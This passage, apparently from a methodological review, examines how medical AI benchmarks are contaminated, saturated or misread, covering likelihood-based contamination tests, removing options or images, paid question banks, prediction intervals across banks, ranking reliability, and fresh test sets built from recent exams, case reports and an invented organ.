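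Xu and colleagues first calculated a Min-K%++ score for each model on each question and subtracted the median score of the other three models. They treated a model as suspect if the difference was greater than 100 on more than 5% of a benchmark's questions. On SLAKE, the difference was greater than 100 on about 24% of the questions for both CheXagent, which specialises in chest X-rays, and LLaVA-OneVision, a general model. The two models also had the same 25 highest-scoring questions. In an earlier draft, Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that the two models had been trained on some of the same data.

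They then added BLIP-2 as an outside baseline, a model very unlikely to have trained on the benchmark. BLIP-2 is a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical image questions. It was above 100 on 19.8% of the SLAKE questions, about the same as the two suspect models when all five models were compared, and it had the same top 25.

Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 scored unusually low across the whole of SLAKE, which pulled down the comparison group's median. This made the remaining models look suspiciously good on questions with short, predictable answers such as "yes" or "no". In a simulation with no contamination, the method still flagged 30.7% of the questions for a clean model.

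Xu and colleagues therefore reject this kind of likelihood score unless the testers include an outside baseline. A signal that also appears in the baseline probably comes from the questions. The check is unreliable if the baseline model was also trained on those questions. BLIP-2 has no documented medical training, but it could still have been trained on SLAKE, which was already public when BLIP-2 came out.

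The researchers also searched for copied images by comparing the benchmark images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers and flagging unusually close matches. One image-comparison model flagged 19.8% of SLAKE's images and 4.9% of VQA-RAD's, while a stricter one flagged 4.2% and 0.9%. But when the researchers looked at all 20 flagged SLAKE images, 19 showed a different patient from the one in the matching figure, scanned from the same angle. The last was a possible duplicate. The four models were also not consistently better at answering questions about the flagged images.

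The shuffling test initially produced two positive results on the three benchmarks. One was for LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA, but the baseline model, BLIP-2, gave the same result, probably because the PathVQA file groups questions by source slide. The other was for Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE, and it did not appear in BLIP-2 or a second baseline. On a public copy of a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, five models had p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0028, while BLIP-2's was 1.000. Xu and colleagues recommend treating that copy as contaminated.

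The evidence for this recommendation is weaker than it looks. A p-value of 1.000 means that almost all of the 10,000 shuffles scored at least as high as the published order, which would hardly ever happen if the order carried no information. BLIP-2's result therefore suggests that the order of the OmniMedVQA file affects scores even for a model that has not memorised it.

The audit's shuffling method also has a problem. Xu and colleagues say they can calculate new p-values from one saved score per question, without rerunning the model. The original test needs a new run for each shuffle, because earlier questions affect the probability of later ones. Shuffling saved scores can show that easy and hard questions cluster in certain parts of the file, but it cannot show that a model has memorised the order of the questions. This also weakens the SLAKE result for Qwen2.5-VL.

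### Rebuilding a question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal could not use likelihood scores because the services they used to run the models did not provide token probabilities, so they devised a test that needs only the model's written output. They showed each model the four options of a question, told it what type of exam the question came from, and asked it to write the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the result tested the same knowledge as the original. They did this for the 2,576 questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. They excluded PubMedQA because its options are always yes, no and maybe.

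The best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, rebuilt 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B rebuilt the fewest, 9.3%. The models averaged 88.4% on the multiple-choice versions of questions they could rebuild and 81.0% on the rest.

This gap gives an estimate of how much the rebuilt questions raise a model's score. If a model rebuilds a share r of the questions and scores g points higher on them than on the rest, dropping them lowers its overall score by r × g. A model that rebuilds 25% of the questions and has the average gap of 7.4 points would lose about 1.9 points (0.25 × 7.4).

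The drop is smaller for the two models that actually rebuild about a quarter, because their gaps are below average. GPT-5.6 Luna has a gap of 4.7 points and would lose 1.2 points, while Qwen 3.7 Plus has a gap of 6.0 and would lose 1.6. None of the twelve models would lose as much as two points.

The calculation does not rule out that contamination adds two points or more to these scores. A model may have learned to connect a patient description with its answer without being able to rebuild the question from its options. Suppose a model had seen every question in training, and this raised its accuracy by five points both on the questions it could rebuild and on those it could not. The gap between the two groups would stay the same, so the calculation would miss all five points.

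A model can also rebuild a question without having memorised it, by inferring it from the answer options. If the options are four possible causes of chest pain, for example, the question is probably about a patient with chest pain. Nananukul and Kejriwal had an AI model review 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. Both runs rated 107 of them as possible to infer from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This is limited evidence against memorisation, because the models that rebuilt the questions were told not to invent patient details.

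Even the small drop of one or two points may not be due to contamination, because easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to rebuild. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could rebuild it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly. Questions published after a model's knowledge cutoff provide a more direct test of whether earlier exposure raised its score.

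### Withholding the options

A model that has not been trained on a question may still find a shortcut to the answer, such as ruling out implausible options or detecting that one is worded differently from the others. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier work in which models given the options but not the question often did better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested models on 2,576 multiple-choice questions, then removed the options to find out how much they helped. The models had to write their own answers, which Claude Sonnet 5 compared with the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop, from 89.8% to 65.9%, and MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, had the largest, from 78.8% to 38.8%. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a model's multiple-choice score reflects its ability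 to use the options rather than its medical knowledge.

The drop does not establish this, because a free-text question is also harder for someone who knows the subject. Part of the difference is simply the loss of lucky guesses. If a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest, the expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/4

After correcting for guessing, a score of 82.3% corresponds to knowing 76.4% of the answers, so about six of the 31 points could come from guessing. The same correction would also lower doctors' scores.

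Some questions also depend on their answer options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a lower second molar in a child, which is impossible to answer without seeing the statements. Another asks which of the options is a tool for gene editing. The key is CRISPR, so TALENs, another gene-editing tool, would be a correct answer that doesn't match the key. MedMCQA scores fell by 35.6 points on average, compared with 28.7 for MedQA, perhaps because MedMCQA has more questions like these.

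The judging was probably not the main problem. An independent veterinarian reviewed 50 of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on the free-text answers, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. But even a judge that compares answers with the key accurately will mark correct answers wrong if the key omits them.

At least one model also seems to have worked differently in the two formats. Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode on the multiple-choice questions, with a recorded average of about 5,700 tokens per question, including the prompt. Without the options, it used about 530. Some of its 36.8-point drop may therefore have come from reasoning less.

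Nananukul and Kejriwal report no human scores without the options, so their results lack a comparison with doctors who answer the questions in both formats. If doctors also lost 31 points, the drop would be weak evidence of how models take tests, but if they lost only 10, the other 21 would need an explanation.

Comparing models with one another avoids part of this problem, since they all face the same harder format. The smaller models trailed the larger ones from the same companies by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them. That increase suggests that multiple-choice scores make small models look closer to large ones than they are, but it disappears when Nananukul and Kejriwal compare odds instead of percentages, because scores near 100% leave little room for a gap.

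### Replacing the right option

Another approach keeps the multiple-choice format but removes the answer that a model might recognise. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician's review, they kept the 68 questions for which this new option was correct. All six models did worse on the altered questions, with drops ranging from about 9 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 38 for Llama 3.3 70B.

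A model that relies on familiar patterns would probably choose the most plausible remaining option, which fits these results. But the altered questions are also harder for people, because recognising a correct diagnosis is easier than being sure that three others are wrong, especially when the question is only which diagnosis is "most likely". A model may also have learned from other exams that "none of the above" is seldom the answer.

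Replacing a wrong option with the same phrase could separate these explanations. The original answer is still available, so any drop in scores must come from the new wording or from losing that wrong option. A panel of doctors could take both versions to show how much harder the task becomes for people who know the material.

The difference between the models is more informative than the average drop. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, got only 6 fewer of the 68 questions right in the altered format, so the format alone does not cause a large drop. Llama 3.3 70B got 26 fewer right. It may have relied more on recognising the answer, or it may just be worse at checking and rejecting every option.

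### Removing the images

For questions that come with a scan or photograph, the equivalent test is to remove the image. In a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Gu and colleagues found that leading models often still chose the right answer without it.

The text of a question may describe the patient's age, symptoms and test results in enough detail for a doctor to make the diagnosis without the image. Such a question is a poor test of image reading, but a model that answers it correctly without the image may still be using sound medical knowledge rather than a shortcut.

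Removing the image gives stronger evidence when clinicians have judged that the questions cannot be answered without it. A model without the image should then do no better than guessing, or should decline to answer. If it does better, it may have memorised the questions, or it may be using clues in the options or knowledge of which diagnoses exam writers tend to choose. The test cannot show which of these is responsible, but it does show that the original score overstated how well the model reads images.

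## Why one private question bank is not enough

Researchers who want questions that a model hasn't seen often use a bank that exam candidates pay to access. They usually call such a bank private, but "gated" is more accurate because anyone can subscribe. The paywall still keeps out many of the programs that collect web pages for training data, so contamination is less likely than with a public set such as MedQA. Many paid banks also record how earlier users answered each question, so testers get a human score without recruiting anyone.

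Two early studies tested models on medical self-assessment questions and compared their scores with human users' averages. *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination* (Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,956 text questions from BoardVitals, a paid bank that the American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology had approved for self-assessment. GPT-4 got 85.0% right and GPT-3.5 got 66.8%, while the bank's users averaged 73.8%. *Performance of Publicly Available Large Language Models on Internal Medicine Board-style Questions* (Tarabanis, Zahid and colleagues, 2024) used 240 questions from the American College of Physicians' self-assessment programme. GPT-4 scored between 77.5% and 80.7%, depending on how the researchers accessed it, and human users averaged 63.6%. These questions came out after January 2022, later than the models'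 training data, and searches on Google and Bing found no copies.

Those models are long out of date, but the design is still in use. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 96.5% on 260 questions from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's paid bank. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had scored 55.8% and 75.8% on the same set. Researchers can use a closed bank to compare several generations of models, provided that the questions don't leak.

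The human scores need careful interpretation. Schubert and colleagues did not know how much training BoardVitals' users had, and users who had practised the same questions before may have raised the average. *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* took its human scores from UWorld, another large bank. UWorld's users were mostly first- and second-year medical students, so beating their average does not show how a model compares with doctors.

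### One publisher's version of an exam

A model that does well on one paid question bank may do worse on another, because each publisher has its own style, choice of topics and level of difficulty.

A model can score very differently on two sets of questions for the same exam. According to *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, an early version of ChatGPT correctly answered 44% of 100 AMBOSS questions for Step 1, but 64.4% of 87 free practice questions from the National Board of Medical Examiners. For Step 2, the scores were 42% and 57.8%. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps this big. The AMBOSS questions may be harder, or ChatGPT may have trained on the free ones. If human candidates also scored 20 points lower on the AMBOSS questions, difficulty would be the better explanation.

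Two samples from the same bank can also give different results. *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions* reports that ChatGPT answered 57.7% of 3,000 AMBOSS questions for Step 2 correctly, well above the 42% on the smaller sample. The two tests may have used different versions of ChatGPT, or questions of different difficulty.

The tester partly controls a test's difficulty by choosing which questions to use. *Comparing Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Medical Training* reports that AMBOSS rated 43.9% of the questions available to one team as easy, 32.6% as intermediate and 23.6% as hard. The team aimed for equal numbers at each level. A model that got 95% of easy questions right, 85% of intermediate ones and 65% of hard ones would score 84.7% on the bank's original mix and 81.7% on an equal mix.

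The choice of topics also affects the score. In Schubert and colleagues' test, GPT-4 got 89.8% of the behavioural, cognitive and psychological questions right, and these made up a quarter of the set. It got 70.9% on epilepsy and seizures, which made up 3%. The same model would have scored lower on a question bank with a larger share of epilepsy questions.

### An answer key that outsiders cannot check

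Experienced US physicians and medical educators write and update AMBOSS's questions, according to *Analyzing Question Characteristics*, and the company has experts review them and tests them on students. This may produce a very good answer key, but outsiders can't check it or assess any changes the company makes to it. Google's team was able to have physicians check MedQA for faulty questions because the whole set is public. Readers can also judge whether System was right to change two answers on the official sample exams.

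Regular updates keep the answer key in line with current medicine, but they also make a result harder to reproduce. A researcher who returns to the bank a year later may find that the publisher has reworded or replaced some questions, or changed their answers. Without a saved copy of the original set, the researcher could not tell whether a different score came from a change in the model or in the test.

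### How private questions get out

*A comparative analysis of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0* used 520 questions from OphthoQuestions, a paid ophthalmology bank, and states that there was "no chance" that these questions were in ChatGPT's training data. A paywall cannot guarantee that, because questions can be copied; MedQA, for example, contains questions scraped from AMBOSS. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Plus in Ophthalmology* describes another test with OphthoQuestions, in which GPT-4 scored 84%, and suggests that the score may be misleading because the testers used publicly available questions. Searching the web for copies, as Tarabanis and colleagues did, is worthwhile, but it can miss pages the search engine has not indexed.

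Testing a model can also expose the questions. In *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education*, researchers pasted 121 AMBOSS questions into four models three times each, for a total of 1,452 submissions of paywalled text. Whether any of it could end up in training data depends on each company's policy and the user's settings. After their first ChatGPT study, Antaki and colleagues asked OpenAI to delete their questions and obtained written confirmation that it would not train on them. For GPT-4, they used OpenAI's API, which they say does not feed users' inputs into training. But they warn that anyone else who uses the same bank could still leak the questions.

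### Selection, interests and access

The dermatology test began with all 182 AMBOSS questions in its category. The researchers dropped 57 for including pictures and four for containing tables. This was reasonable for comparing text-only answers, but it removed just over a third of the questions in a specialty that depends on looking at skin. The remaining 121 questions may be easier or harder than the full set, and readers without a subscription cannot check which.

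Testers can also choose which results to publish. A company might test its model on five banks and announce only the best score. Even if each test were sound, that score would overestimate how well the model would do on another bank. If the company published a list of planned tests in advance, readers could see that four results were missing.

The owner of a private question bank may benefit from a particular result. If one company writes the questions, keeps the answer key and sells the AI product being tested, no independent party checks any step. The score may still be accurate, but readers have less reason to rely on it than if someone else had run the test.

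Anyone who wants to repeat the test may also need consent from the owner of the questions. Antaki and colleagues had written permission from the ophthalmology academy. Cho and Sekaran (2026), in *Comparison of Large Language Model Performance*, obtained permission to use 83 sample questions from the UK's specialist neurology exam and publish the results. Owners can refuse, as the American Board of Internal Medicine did when Tarabanis and colleagues asked it for sample questions. Even without the questions, a published table showing which ones each model answered correctly would at least let others compare two models with McNemar's test.

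### What the confidence interval leaves out

A score from a large question bank can look precise. If a model answers 89% of 1,000 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about 2 points either way. That interval accounts for random variation in which questions were drawn from the bank, but not for differences between that bank and others.

Repeating a test on the same questions cannot reveal how a model's results differ between question sets. In *Performance of large language models*, Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 the same 335 questions from a radiation-biology study guide five times. It gave the same answer all five times on only 79% of the questions, but its score stayed between 80% and 82%, so the random variation in its answers mostly cancelled out. Bertschmann and colleagues still list relying on a single source as a limitation.

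Estimating the differences between banks requires scores from several of them. Suppose a model scores 94%, 92%, 89%, 87% and 83% on five banks. The mean is 89%, and the standard deviation, s, is 4.3 points. A 95% prediction interval estimates where the model's score on one more bank would fall. For k banks, it is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and is larger when there are fewer banks. For five banks it is 2.78, so the interval extends 2.78 × 4.3 × √1.2, or about 13 points, in each direction. It runs from 76% to 100%, capped at the top because a score cannot exceed 100%.

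| What the tester wants to estimate | 95% interval, in points either way |
|---|---|
| The score on all questions in one bank, from 1,000 of them | 2 |
| The average score over all banks of this kind | 5 |
| The score on a sixth bank | 13 |

A tester with only one bank cannot calculate s, and so cannot work out the last two rows. Two banks give a nearly useless estimate. Scores of 94% and 89%, for example, produce a prediction interval of 55 points either way. More banks narrow the interval. If s stayed at 4.3, ten banks would give about 10 points either way, but no number of banks would bring it below 8.4 points, because the banks themselves differ.

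The calculation assumes that the sixth bank is broadly similar to the first five. Scores on five American banks would be poor predictors of the score on a Japanese exam. The calculation also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which cannot be quite right near 100%. Using log odds avoids impossible scores and gives a range of 68% to 97%.

Some of the spread between banks may also come from sampling error. If each of the five scores came from 100 questions, chance would account for about half of the variance.

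The banks must also contain different questions, and banks with different names can share questions. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that the MedBullets training file in its collection is an exact copy of the MedQA file. The researchers looked for overlaps by removing capitals and punctuation, then searching for exact matches and for questions with a high proportion of shared text. Anyone combining banks could do the same before treating them as separate sources.

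### How much real question sets differ

Published results vary far more widely than the confidence interval around their average. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* (Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues, 2026) combined 39 studies and found an average accuracy of 63.7%, with a confidence interval of 60.3% to 67.1%, but individual results ranged from 25% to 100%. Some of that range comes from mixing weak models with strong ones, so the range overstates how much one model's score would change between question sets.

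In *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026) note that GPT-4's reported accuracy ranges from 57% to 81% in pathology and from 50% to 92% in physiology. Small samples explain part of this variation. The 41 studies they combined had a median of 31 questions, and a score of 82% on 31 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

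Cheverko and colleagues also tested whether the type of source, such as a commercial product, a professional body or a free website, affected the results. Neither the source type nor the likelihood that a model could find the questions online explained more than 3% of the variation between studies. Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations*, likewise found similar average accuracies on internal exams (71%) and public databases (73%). For the older models in these studies, keeping questions private made little difference to the average score. But two commercial banks can differ from each other as much as either differs from a free one, so the banks are not interchangeable.

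A model's performance seems to depend on the particular exam. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) compared 120 evaluations on national licensing exams. The model, the exam and its language together explained 89% of the variation between studies. Models tended to do worse on Chinese and Japanese exams and better on German and Peruvian ones.

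Comparing separate studies can't isolate the effect of the question bank, because the studies also differ in their prompts, model versions and samples of questions. Even in four tests that all used the ophthalmology academy's bank, GPT-4 scored 71.6%, 75.8%, 78% and 81%. A better design is to have one team run the same model with the same settings on several banks. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with public benchmarks. Qwen 3.7 Plus's four scores ranged from 81.6% to 94.7%, which would give a prediction interval of about 20 points either way for its score on another benchmark. One of the four benchmarks, PubMedQA, is a different kind of test from the others, so the interval for exam questions alone could be narrower or wider.

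### Do rankings survive when scores shift?

Someone choosing between two models may not care whether the better one scores 94% or 83%. If a harder question bank lowers every model's score by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same, and one bank may be enough to find the best model.

There is decent evidence from outside medicine that model rankings carry over to new questions better than scores do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that scores on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, do not transfer reliably to other image benchmarks, but that models with higher ImageNet scores also tend to do better on those benchmarks. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found that changing the mix of questions in two language benchmarks affected rankings less than scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), researchers used models' known benchmark scores to predict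 their missing ones. The predictions ranked 92.1% of pairs of models correctly when their true scores were at least five points apart, but the leading models on a medical benchmark are often only a point or two apart.

Other results are less reassuring. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six or seven places between their rankings on commonsense benchmarks and their rankings on practical tasks. In medicine, the drop from MedQA to MedBullets ranged from 5.5 points for one model to 16.2 for another, so the gap depends on the model.

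A second set of questions has to be large enough to test a ranking. *Comparative Performance of Multimodal and Unimodal Large Language Models* compared a multimodal system with ChatGPT-5.2 on the management of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT-5.2 scored higher on the main questions (96.0% against 92.0%) but lower on 15 questions from other sources (86.7% against 93.3%). The paper presents the second result as confirming that the findings generalise, although the order reversed. The reversal is also weak evidence, because the gap was a single question and the confidence interval for ChatGPT-5.2 ran from 59.5% to 98.3%.

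A statistically clear gap on one question set can also come from something other than knowledge. On Cho and Sekaran's 83 neurology questions, ChatGPT and Gemini each scored 94.0% and Claude scored 79.5%. ChatGPT correctly answered 13 questions that Claude missed, while Claude correctly answered only one that ChatGPT missed, a difference very unlikely to be chance. But Cho and Sekaran list a "thinking mode" for ChatGPT and Gemini and not for Claude, so the settings may explain some of the gap. A second neurology bank would show whether the gap was specific to these questions, but the models would also need comparable settings.

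To show that a ranking holds across question banks, a tester needs to run every model on the same set of banks and examine the gap between the models on each. The table below adds two invented models to the earlier example. Model A leads both by an average of 2.8 points.

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | Bank 4 | Bank 5 | 95% prediction interval for A's lead on a sixth bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
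| Model A | 94 | 92 | 89 | 87 | 83 | – |
| Model B | 91 | 90 | 85 | 85 | 80 | 0.3 to 5.3 points |
| Model C | 91 | 93 | 83 | 88 | 76 | −8.7 to 14.3 points |

Model A would probably beat Model B on a sixth bank, though nobody could predict either score closely. Its lead over Model C is much less dependable, because Model C scores higher on two of the five banks. Testing on only the first bank would have shown Model A leading both Model B and Model C by the same three points.

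Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the same reasoning to rankings of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Without the terms for the software that connects a model to its tools, their measure of a ranking's reliability is

reliability = M / (M + B/b + Q/(bq))

Here M is the variance in the models' overall ability, B is the variance from particular models doing better or worse on particular benchmarks, and Q is the remaining variance from individual questions and chance. The number of benchmarks is b, and the number of questions in each is q. Increasing b shrinks both the B and Q terms, but increasing q shrinks only the Q term, so even unlimited questions from one benchmark would not reduce the B term.

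In one study, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Those benchmarks were not medical, so the gain may differ in size for medical question banks, but the same algebra applies. A tester who can run 1,000 questions will usually learn more about a ranking from 200 questions in each of five banks than from 1,000 in one.

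## Building a new test set from recent exams, case reports and invented medicine

A tester who cannot access several question banks, or who suspects that they have leaked, can build a test from material that did not exist when developers trained the models. This is usually a time-split set, which contains only material published after the latest knowledge cutoff among the tested models. If three models have cutoffs in March, June and August, only items from September onwards are new to all of them, and adding a model with an October cutoff shrinks the set further.

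Recent exams, case reports and online discussions with doctors can supply such items. A tester can also invent the medical content, so that neither a model nor a doctor could have studied it.

### Newly sat exams

Exams are the source that takes the least work because an examining body has already written and checked the questions. The tester waits for the exam and its answer key to be published, copies the questions into a structured file, and runs the models before the exam can enter their training data. Large exams also come with results from thousands of human candidates.

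Health graduates in Spain compete for specialist training posts through national multiple-choice exams, with separate ones for medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The health ministry released the 2026 medicine exam on 25 January. Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues ran models on it two days later for *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination* (2026). GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in 2025, answered 199 of the 200 questions correctly in its best run. Candidates who entered their answers in an exam-preparation app averaged 65.7%.

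García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, extended the test to all four exam papers, which had 839 valid questions. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts, making 12 configurations. The best scored 94.8%.

These exam papers were new but already close to saturated. For 828 of the questions, the researchers had candidates' results as well as an answer from every configuration. All 12 configurations got the same 668 right and the same ten wrong, so only 150 questions could separate them. GPT-5.2's six configurations finished within eight questions of one another on the full set. A new paper protects against contamination, but it is no harder than last year's, and models keep improving. OpenAI's o1 had already scored 93.2%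 on the medicine paper that candidates sat in January 2025.

Part of the remaining gap comes from missing images rather than ability. The program that sent the nursing and pharmacy questions to the models left out the images for 34 questions. GPT-5.2's best run scored 95.9% on the group of 828 questions but got only one of the 11 questions outside it right, and ten of those 11 were nursing questions with missing images. Some questions don't need their images, however. Carpio Salmerón and colleagues report that a panel of exam-school instructors correctly answered all 24 image questions on the medicine paper without seeing the images.

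Keeping only the questions that people find difficult may not make a test much harder for models, because the two groups often struggle with different questions. García-Hidalgo and colleagues compared item facility, the share of test-takers who answer a question correctly, between candidates and models. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that both groups found the same questions hard and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation is low partly because the models' near-perfect scores leave most questions tied. But in a simulation where models found the same questions hard as people did and were simply better overall, the expected correlation was 0.63 even with those ties. All 12 model configurations correctly answered 147 questions that fewer than half of the candidates got right.

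A narrower selection does lower the scores. The configurations averaged 79.5% on the questions where the candidates' most popular answer was wrong, compared with 96.2% on the rest. The risk is that the key is more likely to be faulty when most candidates disagree with it.

Examiners often correct a new exam after releasing it. Spain's medicine exam includes ten reserve questions to replace disputed ones, according to *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty*. In 2026, the ministry used six of them.

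Scoring against a preliminary answer key can understate models' accuracy, as happened with Brazil's 2026 national medical exam. In *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination*, da Silva, Roeder and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the exam's 99 valid questions five times each. Charcot, a Brazilian medical system, came first with 97.0%, and GPT-5 scored 94.3%. On question 77, all ten models chose B in every run, but the preliminary key listed D. The examining body later changed the key to B, which adds one percentage point to every model's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

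Agreement between models is a good reason to recheck a key, but it doesn't prove the key wrong. On eight other questions, at least three models chose the same non-keyed option in every run, and da Silva and colleagues report no corrections to those keys. On one of these, about a patient who had abandoned tuberculosis treatment, seven models chose the same non-keyed answer. Charcot chose the keyed answer, which followed Brazilian health ministry guidance. The practical solution is to run the models immediately, save their answers, and score them once the final key is out.

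Even a new exam will repeat topics from earlier years, and examiners may reuse old questions. García-Hidalgo and colleagues did not check for such overlap, and they warn that the release date alone cannot rule out earlier exposure to similar material. Question writers also keep their habits from one exam to the next. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6% on the Spanish questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

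### Recent case reports

A case report is an article in which doctors describe one patient's illness and treatment, often because the case was unusual. Journals publish case reports year-round, so a tester does not have to wait for the next exam, but someone must turn each report into questions.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built the *LiveClin* test set mostly with OpenAI's o3 model. They started from case reports published in the first half of 2025 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers.

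| Stage | Who or what did the work | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling reports from 72 groups of diseases | GPT-4.1 sorted the reports | 2,150 |
| Writing and revising the questions | Two copies of o3 | 2,092 |
| Screening | Another copy of o3 | 1,869 |
| Medical review | 239 physicians | 1,822 |
| Balancing the diseases | Random sampling within each group | 1,407 |

For each case, one copy of o3 wrote an opening scenario and three to six questions with ten options each. Each question added information, taking the case from the first assessment to treatment and follow-up. A second copy criticised the questions, and the first revised them until the second rated all of them accurate and more than 60% demanding enough. The screening copy then checked each question against the report and judged whether someone who had not read the report could work out the answer. Physicians repeated both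 checks, and a second physician reviewed the first one's work.

The medical review was by far the largest expense, taking 1,772 hours and costing about $42,300, or $30 for each case in the final set. In a separate trial, Wang and colleagues compared o3's questions with questions written by physicians. For every 100 reports, the physicians' work took 189 hours and cost $4,534, while the full o3 process cost $244. With medical review included, the o3 version costs about $2,500, a little over half as much as having physicians write the questions. The physicians' questions would also need review, which the $4,534 doesn't cover.

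Quality was similar in that trial. Reviewers passed 92.5% of the physicians' questions and 93.0% of those that o3 had written and revised. But the physicians' questions were easier for models. Three older models all answered the same 38.5% of them correctly, compared with 5.5% of o3's.

The physicians who reviewed the main set rejected only 47 of 1,869 cases. Perhaps o3 had already removed nearly all the bad ones. But the physicians also saw o3's explanations of its verdicts and read the questions in o3's Chinese translations, both of which could have made them more likely to agree with it. Giving some physicians the same cases without the explanations would show how much the explanations influenced them.

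The best model got 35.7% of LiveClin's cases right, but a case counts as correct only if the model answers every question in it correctly. Cases have an average of 4.69 questions. If errors were independent, a model that answered a share p of single questions correctly would get about p^4.69 of the cases right, so 35.7% of cases corresponds to roughly 80% of single questions. Much of the apparent difference between the LiveClin and Spanish exam scores therefore comes from the scoring rule, although LiveClin still leaves far more room for improvement.

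Case reports also overrepresent rare diseases. Wang and colleagues had clinicians label each case as rare or common and found that most models' scores on the two groups differed by at most five points. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1 did better on the rare cases.

### Online clinical discussions

Medical websites provide a steadier supply of cases, which are closer to what people ask doctors every day. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects new cases every week from four English and Chinese sites. The system removes duplicates and keeps a post only if it dates from January 2023 or later, contains only text, concerns a clinical topic and has a reply from a verified physician.

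Three AI agents then turn each discussion into a test case:

1. The screener extracts the patient's details, the question and the physician's advice.
2. The validator checks that the question is a clinical one and that the post supplies more than half of the information needed to answer it. It also compares the advice with published medical evidence, and rejects the case if any part of the advice contradicts that evidence.
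3. The controller rejects the case if any detail is missing from the original discussion.

The result was 2,756 cases. Models write free-text answers, and GPT-4.1 grades each one against a rubric of weighted criteria that another model derives from the physician's advice. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%.

Physicians don't have to approve each case, so weekly updates are practical. Two physicians checked a sample of 50 cases and approved about 98% or more of the patient descriptions and the advice. With a sample that small, as many as one case in ten could still be faulty.

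The reference answers are a bigger weakness. A busy physician replying online may leave out sensible advice, and a model that includes it gets no credit. The validator also accepts cases missing almost half of the necessary information, and the physician may have filled the gaps with assumptions that don't belong in a careful answer. A score of 39.2% therefore does not mean that about 60% of the model's advice was wrong.

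### Invented medicine

Griot and colleagues avoided the problem of cutoffs by inventing an organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then used their own textbook to write four-option questions. They produced 488 questions in English, along with French translations. The method needs little human work, most of which is writing the original account and checking samples.

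The models had no access to the textbooks, so they could not have learned the answers, but they averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who answered a sample of 100 questions each got 27%, about what random guessing would give.

Some of the clues were in the answer options. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% on the complete questions and 46.5% when given only the options. In its written reasoning, it sometimes favoured the most specific option or assumed that an invented disease would behave like a real autoimmune disease.

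Practice on exam questions also seemed to help. Two medical models based on Mistral 7B did better than the original in English, although their extra training could not have taught them anything about the Glianorex. One of them had trained only on multiple-choice questions. Neither improved in French, so the benefit may have been tied to the language they practised in. Models that scored higher on MedQA also tended to score higher on the Glianorex questions.

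This is strong evidence that models can do well on some multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject, but it doesn't show that they get 64% on a real exam the same way. Language models wrote the Glianorex questions, and other language models may be good at guessing what a similar model would invent. Exams written by people may contain fewer clues, or different ones. The human comparison is also weak, because the two physicians realized they were guessing and may not have looked very hard for patterns.

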